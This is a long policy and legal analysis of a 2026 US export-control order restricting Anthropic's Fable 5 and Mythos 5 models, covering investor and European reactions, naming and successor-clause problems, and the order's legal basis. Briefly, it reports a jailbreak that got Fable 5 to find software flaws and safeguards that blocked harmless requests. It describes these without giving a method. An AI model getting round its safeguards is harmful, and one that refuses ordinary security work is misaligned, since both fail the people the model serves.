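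Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that closing price, the company was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), about a third more than in May.

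Anthropic might have been worth even more without the order. Researchers could compare Italian companies' share prices before and after the ChatGPT restriction, but they can't do the same for Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares in June. The offering does show that investors didn't see the company as permanently crippled.

Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Although the order named the company rather than its models, it too could be read as a sign of political disfavour.

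### Why Europeans blamed American technology in general

Many European politicians concluded that Europe depended too heavily on the United States. They could instead have decided that Anthropic was a risky supplier and recommended OpenAI, whose models stayed on sale. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist French presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right.

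Official bodies also reacted quickly. On June 15, the French AI and Digital Council published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which called the order a significant step towards making it normal for countries to cut off foreign services and proposed ways to make Europe more independent. A European Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the implications for users in the EU.

On June 16, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, a French developer. He added that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French supplier (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). A government is unlikely to pick its suppliers within four days of the order, so the order probably gave Lecornu a good moment to announce choices France had mostly made already.

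The EU was also trying to reduce its dependence on American technology before the order. Szczepanski notes in *Fable 5* (2026) that the Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package just days earlier. The order seems to have reinforced an existing view of the United States as unreliable, as GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says. Szczepanski also thinks Europe has plenty of plans but lacks the technology to carry them out, which would limit how many customers could leave American suppliers.

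Naming two models therefore did little to contain the diplomatic damage, even though every other American model stayed on sale. Allies were reacting to how suddenly Washington had cut them off and to being treated like adversaries. Two weeks later, the limits on GPT-5.6 made their broader conclusion look more reasonable. Amodei seemed to recognise the danger at the G7 summit in France on June 17, where he urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation, Herrera and Nolan reported.

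### The security experts' letter

The open letter against the order had nearly 150 signatures by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised the letter and told Axios that officials had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Developers who believed him might make their models refuse ordinary software repairs, which would hurt defenders more than attackers.

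The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* rejects two of the four readings. The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and writing exploits, but said the models were not unique, since many signatories used other models for the same work every day. They also denied that the safeguards were weak, writing that Fable 5's protections were so strict that security professionals had joked about them on launch day.

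They did not reject all government control, but they asked that any regulation rest on scientific evaluations, go through a democratic process and give developers time to fix problems.

The signatories knew the subject well, but some run companies that depend on access to good models. Most of them probably hadn't read Amazon's report, since the letter presents its account of the research only as "our understanding". The letter is strong evidence that security professionals thought the order would hurt them, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the finding was.

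### Do developers advertise danger?

If the signatories were right that Mythos was not unique, Anthropic may have exaggerated its danger to make it sound impressive. Critics had made similar accusations well before the order. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would burden its competitors.

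*Quantitative Analysis* describes a popular comment on the forum Hacker News that put the accusation more simply. The comment imagined a "Doomsday Device Company" that constantly promotes its device as the best and most powerful while arguing that such devices are too dangerous and need regulation.

For a model that finds software flaws, largely the same ability makes it both dangerous and useful, so any warning about the danger also advertises the product. Anthropic also benefited from both sides of the argument in June. It had advertised Mythos 5 as the strongest cybersecurity model in the world, then defended Fable 5 by pointing out that other models could do what Amazon had shown. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak gave access only to ordinary abilities, but the change of emphasis understandably made people suspicious.

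The best reply is that Mythos Preview's abilities were real. Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by the model in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, although most of the flaws were not working exploits and developers had patched only 97. Krikorian is not neutral, since Mozilla had early access to the model and he opposed the order, but bug fixes are much easier to check than a company's predictions about catastrophe.

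Anthropic also gave up sales because of its warnings. It kept the first Mythos model from the general public, and it admitted that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days carried "real costs for us with customers". A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warnings and skipped the precautions. The precautions don't disprove the charge of regulatory capture, though, since a company might accept short-term losses to get rules that favour it later. Anthropic's call for a law that would let the government block unsafe models is consistent with both concern about safety and a wish for favourable rules.

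Anthropic's prospectus was addressed to investors, the people the company most needed to impress. It warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz, who worries about those risks himself, thought the company had played them down and tried to sound as normal as possible. That is some evidence against the view that Anthropic uses extinction mainly as a sales pitch. It doesn't settle whether the company exaggerates hacking ability, which is much easier to sell to customers than extinction risk.

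Talk of danger does not seem to have led businesses to buy much of Fable 5. In the Ramp figures, the model accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thought businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. A reputation for alarming models might still help Anthropic sell its cheaper ones, but the spending figures can't show why customers chose them.

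## How long a rule tied to a model's name lasts

Officials can withdraw a rule that names a model, or a court can strike it down. Both have happened to orders against AI companies. Lutnick withdrew his after eighteen days, and the Rome court annulled the Garante's fine. A rule can also stay in force but no longer cover the models that matter, because the developer has released another model. This attracts less attention because no official or court has to make a decision.

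Lutnick's letter of June 12 used both the models' full names, with version numbers, and their family names, in the phrase "the Mythos or Fable models". The phrase most likely referred only to the two models named in full, but a company facing criminal penalties might not want to rely on that reading.

In his second letter, Lutnick switched to the term "Covered Models", which Axios and the Washington Examiner quoted without its definition. He wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models. If the term meant only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "releases" must have meant putting them back on sale. In his third letter, four days later, he mentioned future releases separately, which he would hardly have needed to do if "Covered Models" already included them. This is weak evidence, but it also suggests that the term covered only the two named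 models.

A rule that names a model family can also cover earlier models. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview, which its partners had been using since April. Anthropic said it had disabled only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Axios wrote in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that vetted partners had been able to use Mythos Preview "before Friday", which might mean that they lost access to it as well.

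### Five ways a model can change

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. In the system card, Anthropic reported that they matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. If the June order had still been in force, on the narrow reading it would have restricted the older, weaker models but not these two.

Reading the order as covering both families solves that problem for only three weeks. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, from a line of models that Lutnick never mentioned. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives Opus 5.5's scores with the safeguards off. It scored 67.6% on the CyScenarioBench test and 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 61.7% and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. These are Anthropic's own tests, but they suggest that Opus 5.5 without safeguards was probably better at hacking than the models that had alarmed officials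 in June. Even the broad reading would not have covered it. The public gets Opus 5.5 only with safeguards, but the same was true of Fable 5.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually for a particular job. It changes the weights slightly and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. It makes more sense for a regulator to identify a fine-tuned copy by the model it came from than by a digital fingerprint of its weights, because changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint.

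When OpenAI retires one of its own models, it already retires the fine-tuned versions on the same schedule. It can do this because those copies run on its servers, and Anthropic could trace copies of Fable 5 just as easily. When anyone can download a model's weights, officials may have no record of who fine-tuned them. The letter's wording probably covers a fine-tuned Fable 5 that Anthropic still sells as Fable 5. If Anthropic gave the copy a new name, a court would have to decide whether "Claude Fable 5 Model" referred to the name or to the weights.

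A rule tied to a model's name can cover too much as well as too little. The Fable 5 that returned on July 1 had the same weights as the one Anthropic had taken offline, plus a new classifier. Many users insisted it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm needed a day to show that the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Both readings of the letter would have covered the repaired model, so Lutnick had to withdraw the controls to let it back on the market.

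A model's safeguards can also loosen while its name stays the same. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards so that they blocked fewer harmless requests. An official who approved the model on June 30 would have approved a slightly different product from the one later offered under that name. Older Claude models had a date in the identifier that software developers use, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", but Fable 5's identifier, "claude-fable-5", has none.

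Even a dated identifier can cause confusion. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether shutting down "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" would also end "gpt-5-mini", or whether the short name would move to a different model. Another user thought the schedule was clear in this case but said it had not been for GPT-4 Turbo. An order that named only "GPT-5 mini" would be ambiguous in the same way, and misreading it could bring penalties.

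A developer can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a smaller model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The new model shares no weights with the original and has its own name, so neither of Lutnick's phrases would cover it. His order could stop a foreign lab from querying Fable 5. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce might defend its control over remote access as a way to prevent distillation, since Anthropic has often complained that labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. But once a lab has the answers, restricting Fable 5 doesn't stop the lab from training or using the new model.

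Officials could extend the order to any model trained on Fable 5's output. They would have to decide how much of this output a model must have trained on to be covered, because the public web is full of text that Claude wrote and a rival could train on some of it by accident. They would also need a capability test, since a distilled copy may write like the original but have none of its hacking ability.

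**An internal model with no public name.** On the narrow reading, the first letter barred foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but let them keep working on whatever Anthropic was training next. Officials cannot name a model they don't know about, and a company that feared an order could avoid giving its internal models lasting names.

Officials could instead describe the model, for instance as the most capable one that Anthropic has trained so far. Anthropic took a similar approach on June 30, when it promised the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. That description covers unnamed models, although Anthropic has to judge whether a model qualifies.

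### What happened to versions 5.1 and 5.2

No publicly known order has restricted the later versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 to everyone on September 1 and kept Mythos 5.1 for its trusted access programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). On the same day, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, put Fable 5.1 on GovCloud, its cloud for American government agencies and regulated industries (AWS, 2026). Less than twelve weeks earlier, a report by Amazon researchers had helped take Fable 5 off the market.

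Fable 5.1 also permits much of what the June dispute was about. Anthropic had got the controls lifted by blocking the method Amazon had used to make Fable 5 find security flaws. But in September any customer could openly ask Fable 5.1 for roughly the same thing, since the model "will allow vulnerability discovery in source code at all access levels", according to its system card. Anthropic still blocks riskier requests.

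Officials may have come to accept that finding flaws in source code is mostly defensive work, or they may never have minded it much, if their real worry was foreign access to Mythos. Either way, just one new version showed that the June order had become a poor guide to what the government would tolerate.

Anthropic launched version 5.2 on November 9 on similar terms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June, by contrast, Lutnick had decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 by listing them in an annex. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are still one model with different safeguards, and that Britain's AISI was among the testers.

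Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, almost 15 points above Mythos 5.1. The government restricted the weakest of the three generations and left the strongest on sale. That would be very strange under a fixed limit on hacking ability, so it seems more likely that Anthropic's safeguards and its promise of early access had satisfied officials. If so, the controls that matter now are unrelated to the names in the order.

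### How quickly names go out of date

endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software stays supported, lists the release dates of Claude models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the dates on which they leave the company's API. The gap before the next version matters more for a named order than the retirement date does.

| Model | Released | Days until next version | Retirement |
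|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 75 | June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 111 | August 5, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 73 | January 22, 2027 (planned) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 42 | Not before April 16, 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 84 | Not before June 9, 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 69 | Not before September 1, 2027 |

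Anthropic usually sells a Claude model for a year or a little more, but the model is the newest in its line for only two or three months. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic released a new Opus every 60 days on average.

OpenAI keeps some models longer. It released o3 in April 2025 and will remove it from the API on December 11, 2026, about 20 months later, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. Retirement dates can also differ by product. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but plans to keep it in the API until April 2027. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host.

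The American order lasted 18 days and the Italian restriction on ChatGPT about four weeks. Both periods are shorter than every gap in the table, so nobody had to decide whether either order covered a new version. The orders that have lasted longer are tied to companies or services, which change less often than models. The Garante's restriction on DeepSeek, which names two companies and a service, was still in force more than a year later, although DeepSeek had released several new models by then. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic names the company and has stayed in force through several generations of Claude.

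Writing a general rule takes far longer than either emergency order lasted. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined 16 significant rules and found that they took about four years on average. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about two dozen versions of Opus in that time. BIS can work faster because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments. It still took a year to revise the chip limits that Nvidia had designed around.

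Naming a model may not give officials enough time to write a better rule, because a successor arrives in perhaps ten weeks and the better rule takes at least a year.

A license requirement that applies "until further notice" could also outlast its practical use, remaining in force for a model that nobody has been able to buy for years. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, though, and hopes to make them available again one day.

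### Successor clauses and what they cost

The obvious way to make such a rule last longer is to add a successor clause. If Lutnick had restricted "Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any successor model", the later models covered would have depended on the meaning of "successor".

If the word means the next model with the same family name, Anthropic can avoid the order by choosing a new name. The change would not look suspicious, since the company had introduced the Mythos name only in April. If the word means any later Anthropic model, the clause covers Haiku 5.5, a small model that the company released in October, and the order becomes a license requirement for almost everything Anthropic makes. Officials could avoid both problems by covering any later model that is at least as good at hacking. But they would need a test and a pass mark, which they could also apply to OpenAI's and Google's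 models, and the order would no longer need to name any model.

A broad successor clause catches evasion by turning the order into a general rule, but the rule has no published criteria and applies to only one company. The developer has to guess which of its products count. Officials decide afterwards, model by model, and can change their minds. A cautious developer would probably ask permission for every release, including harmless ones.

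Officials could keep more precision by naming each new version in a short notice soon after its release, much as Lutnick kept an annex of approved customers. That is manageable for one company, but with ten companies and several model families each, Commerce would be issuing notices nearly every week, and each would need a reason. It would be simpler to write that reason into a general rule that applies to every company.

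### What happened when drug laws named substances

Drug regulators have had this problem for half a century. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 relies on lists of named chemicals. Around 1980, illegal laboratories began selling alpha-methylfentanyl, a slightly altered version of the opioid fentanyl with similar effects. It was legal until the government listed it in 1981, and by then chemists could make other versions.

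Congress first tried to speed up listing in 1984 by letting officials list a substance temporarily in an emergency. Such a listing can now last two years, with a possible third. Officials still had to list each new drug separately, so in 1986 Congress passed the Federal Analogue Act, which works like a successor clause. It bans substances meant for human consumption if they are "substantially similar" in structure to a drug on the two strictest lists and have, or are claimed to have, a similar effect.

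Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one compound, partly because scientists disagreed about whether it was similar enough to a banned drug. In 2015 the Supreme Court made prosecutions harder by requiring proof of what the defendant knew about the substance. The Act stayed in force, but the seller of a new compound might not learn whether it was illegal until a trial.

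In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole class instead, covering compounds that differ from fentanyl in specified parts of the molecule. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. The GAO reported in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) that law enforcement encounters with these fentanyl variants fell by almost 90% between the two years before the ban and the two years after it. China also restricted the class in 2019, so the American ban may not explain the whole drop. Deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising after the ban because the main cause was ordinary fentanyl, which was already on the list.

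Sellers can also move to a different class. In 2013, Japan banned one family of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis. *Changes in the prevalence of new psychoactive substances* (Kikura-Hanajiri et al., 2014) tested products from before and after the ban and found that sellers had switched to compounds outside the family.

Ireland and Britain went further and banned the sale of nearly all psychoactive substances, with exceptions such as alcohol. *So prohibition can work?* (Smyth and colleagues, 2015) reported that the share of teenagers with problematic use of the new drugs at a Dublin treatment service fell from 14% to zero within a year of the Irish ban, but it covered only one clinic and had no comparison group. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act* (2018) covered the whole British market. It found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs and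 fewer adults used them, but street dealers had taken over some of the trade and homeless people were still using them heavily.

Based on this evidence, broader definitions stop slightly altered copies better than names do. However, they do little about the original problem and leave sellers and courts with much less certainty.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Drug makers altered fentanyl to get around the law, whereas Anthropic would have released Fable 5.1 even if Commerce had never restricted Fable 5. A model's name goes out of date even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. A class of models is also harder for regulators to define, because a laboratory can tell from a compound's structure whether it belongs to the fentanyl family, but nobody can tell from a model's weights how well it hacks.

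### The case for a short-lived order

Perhaps an emergency order should use a name that soon goes out of date. Officials acting quickly on incomplete evidence shouldn't write rules for next year's models, and a narrow order limits the damage if they are mistaken. It also forces them to reconsider the evidence before restricting another model. Commerce would have needed a new order, preferably with new evidence, to restrict Fable 5.1, but a successor clause would have let it restrict that model without one.

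This is a good argument for short orders but a weaker one for relying on model names to limit how long they last. An outdated order still applies to the old model. If Lutnick had never withdrawn his controls, on the narrow reading a Canadian company could use Fable 5.2 today but would need a license for the weaker Fable 5. An expiry date avoids that problem. Stanzione's urgent order against ChatGPT would have lapsed after 30 days if the Garante's board had not ratified it, and Lutnick could have given himself a similar deadline.

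A short-lived order can also have lasting effects. Mayer Brown warned that if BIS extended the reasoning behind the letter, any company selling AI products through the cloud could face the same treatment, particularly for tools that find software flaws. The withdrawal of the controls on two models left that reasoning in place. Lutnick also said afterwards that he had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests that he, at least, now saw launches as needing government approval.

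How much Anthropic has to clear with officials is disputed. *Fable 6*, a LessWrong forum commentary posted just after the controls ended, argued that the company's promises cover only releases that pose plausible risks. It cited Sonnet 5, a less powerful model that Anthropic released on June 30, apparently without asking anyone or drawing objections from the government.

The same commentary quotes Stamos, who had organised the security experts' letter, predicting that American developers would have to block far more security work. Its author disagreed and expected the safeguards never to be so obstructive again. So far, the author's forecast has been more accurate for Anthropic. By September, Fable 5.1 was blocking fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, even though Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

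The order's effect on what Fable refuses to do seems to have faded within about two months. Anthropic's promise to show officials its most capable models before release has no end date and applies whatever the company calls them.

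## Legal limits on singling out one product or company

American law has no general rule against restricting a single product or company. An official who does so needs authority from a statute and must respect the constitutional rights that companies share with people. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic looks weaker on statutory authority than on constitutional rights, though no court has ruled on either.

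### The two provisions behind the June letter

Lutnick cited one statute and one regulation. The statute, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and expressly allows the department to do so by telling one person that they need a license. But according to the text on FindLaw, the power covers only technology that the government has already identified through a regular interagency process, which must include a public comment period. There is no public sign that anyone did this for Fable 5, Mythos 5 or frontier models in general.

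The regulation, section 744.22, has no such requirement. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the exports will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world, which Harvard Law Review described as odd for a rule about a short list of countries. The government could answer that Russian military intelligence would be unlikely to subscribe from Moscow under its own name.

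Under the same regulation, BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. So on paper, even a company in Canada could use Fable 5 only if Anthropic overcame that presumption and obtained a license.

### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Both provisions cover only exports and similar transfers. The letter therefore applies to ordinary customers only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as such a transfer. When a customer abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and the customer receives only an answer.

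Syfert's copy of *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Using Fable 5 reveals little, if anything, about its weights.

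BIS's past advice supports this reading. BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet is a service outside the export rules, so the provider "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". Seventeen years later, Anthropic had to shut down two models because it could not check its customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) likewise found no export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

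Many in Congress seem to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. A pending bill is fairly weak evidence of what the existing law means, since its sponsors may only want to clarify it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority over cloud services.

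Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers and barred only the foreign employees who handle the weights. But few companies would act on that reading when the letter threatens criminal penalties.

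The government's best argument is that the model's answers are themselves exports. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they can cover software for carrying out cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes instructions for building such software and sends them to someone in Moscow, technical information has left the country. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers this. The cloud opinions don't rule it out either, and in 2014 BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". Those opinions concerned customers who ran programs or processed their own data on someone else's machines, whereas a model that explains how to exploit a flaw provides information, much as a consultant would.

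But this argument only justifies controlling dangerous answers, and nearly all of Fable 5's answers are harmless. Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Lutnick also restricted the models themselves, without mentioning their answers or saying which controlled items they would help someone build.

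The risk of distillation is probably not enough to turn access into an export, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules already tolerate a similar risk. They exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The letter's legal basis is much stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly on the weights. BIS said in a 2011 opinion that maintaining a cloud provider's servers did not make customers' content a deemed export, but that a foreign employee's access to controlled technology could still require a license (summarised in Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*).

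### The missing review and the questions from Congress

S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler replied at the July hearing that the letter needed no interagency review. That was a fair answer under the regulation, because BIS can notify a company on its own. It doesn't address the statute, under which other departments help decide which technologies qualify before Commerce controls any of them. Lutnick could perhaps rely on the regulation alone, but then his case would depend entirely on a military-intelligence risk for which he gave no evidence.

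The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 had noticed this problem. In the letter, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip those steps. They cited the wrong paragraph, but the requirement exists. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. On equal treatment, they asked whether other developers would get similar letters and whether Commerce would go through public rulemaking before applying the control generally. Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on June 26, the deadline they had set for a response.

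At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler seemed to see the Anthropic letter as a useful precedent. When asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said developers now knew BIS could restrict their models if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme in Trump's June executive order.

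### Why no court ruled

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, but it negotiated over the export letter instead of suing. Semafor described "intense, daily talks", and both models were available again within three weeks. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer and angered the officials whose approval Anthropic needed.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company filed its complaint in Washington on June 23, asked the court to vacate the order and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

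Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export control statute and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and is exempt from the president's emergency economic powers. Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as missing from the export rules, but a clause in section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its power on anything the exemption protects. If a court agreed that the category covers Fable 5's answers, it might have to rule that Lutnick could not use the statute he relied on.

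Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm represented Legion, so it is not a neutral critic of Lutnick's letters.

Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception when the government stops voluntarily and could easily start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the no-fly list, because it had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose the license requirement. But Legion was a small company whose software was working again, so it had little reason to pay for a test case.

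The case would also have been hard to win. Courts can usually strike down arbitrary federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from that review. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an official acted entirely outside his powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second argument to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

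A short order can therefore end before any judge decides whether it was lawful, and Commerce can send the next developer a similar letter under the same uncertain authority. Naming one company makes this more likely. A general rule would have affected several developers and far more customers, and at least one of them might have had the money and patience to keep suing.

### Bills of attainder

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom members of Congress considered subversive. To decide whether a law punishes, courts ask whether the burden it imposes resembles a traditional punishment, whether the law reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether lawmakers meant to punish.

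Companies have mostly lost these cases when the law concerned government purchasing. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Although the ban named the company, the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2018 because it reasonably protected government computers from Russian interference. A federal court in Texas used similar reasoning in 2020 to reject Huawei's challenge to a law that kept its equipment out of federal purchasing.

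Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, did win its challenge to a law that singled it out. After an accident shut down its nuclear plant, the state legislature barred the company from passing the costs of the outage on to customers. In 2002 a federal appeals court found that the legislature had judged the company guilty and punished it.

The ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems closely resembles the Kaspersky ban and would probably survive a challenge under the Bill of Attainder Clause. A statute that took one developer's model off the whole market would be more vulnerable, because it would do far more damage to the company. Anthropic could not easily have used the clause against Lutnick, since courts have generally applied it to legislatures and not to executive officials. This leaves a gap in export law, because officials who restrict one company are also exempt from the usual review for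 arbitrariness.

### Free speech

The leading case on a law that names one communication service is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The law named both, but it also let the president designate other apps controlled by foreign adversaries, after public notice and a report to Congress.

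The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened free speech. Because Congress's reason for the law was unrelated to what people said on TikTok, the justices used a moderately strict test, which required the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. They held that the law met this test because it was meant to keep China from collecting the data of 170 million American users. They accepted that TikTok's size, its data collection and China's potential control over it justified treating it differently. They added that a law aimed at a different speaker would need its own analysis.

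Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech, though American users could also claim a right to receive them. If the same test applied to the June letter, keeping hacking tools from foreign spies would surely count as an important interest. The government would have more trouble with the rest of the test, which would require it to explain why it needed to cut off every foreigner, including those living in the United States, on evidence it had not described, whereas Congress had spent years investigating TikTok.

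Anthropic would have a stronger speech claim if it could prove that officials acted to punish it for its opinions, as Judge Lin found in the California case against the Pentagon. The evidence of that motive is weaker for the June letter. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Hegseth didn't sign it, and Amazon's finding gave officials a reason unrelated to Anthropic's views.

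### Unequal treatment of one company

A person or company can complain of unequal treatment even if nobody else has suffered it. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village wanted a 33-foot strip of Grace Olech's land before it would connect her house to the water supply. It had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". Such a plaintiff must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar situation without a rational basis.

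Anthropic could compare itself with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5 on the reported flaws. It would probably still lose, because courts treat almost any plausible reason for the difference in treatment as rational. Officials could say that Mythos 5 was better at hacking, or that they had a report about one model and not the other. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court also suggested that the theory fits poorly where officials must use discretion. For example, a traffic officer who stops only one of many speeding drivers does not violate that driver's right to equal treatment.

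### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act.

The most relevant national security case is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond to it.

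This looks like the strongest constitutional objection to Lutnick's letter. Anthropic says the government gave it 90 minutes' warning and only verbal evidence. Commerce would reply that Ralls already owned its wind farms, whereas nobody has a right to export. The Supreme Court has said since at least 1904 that there is no vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could point out that the order also disrupted its business at home and barred some of its own staff from their work.

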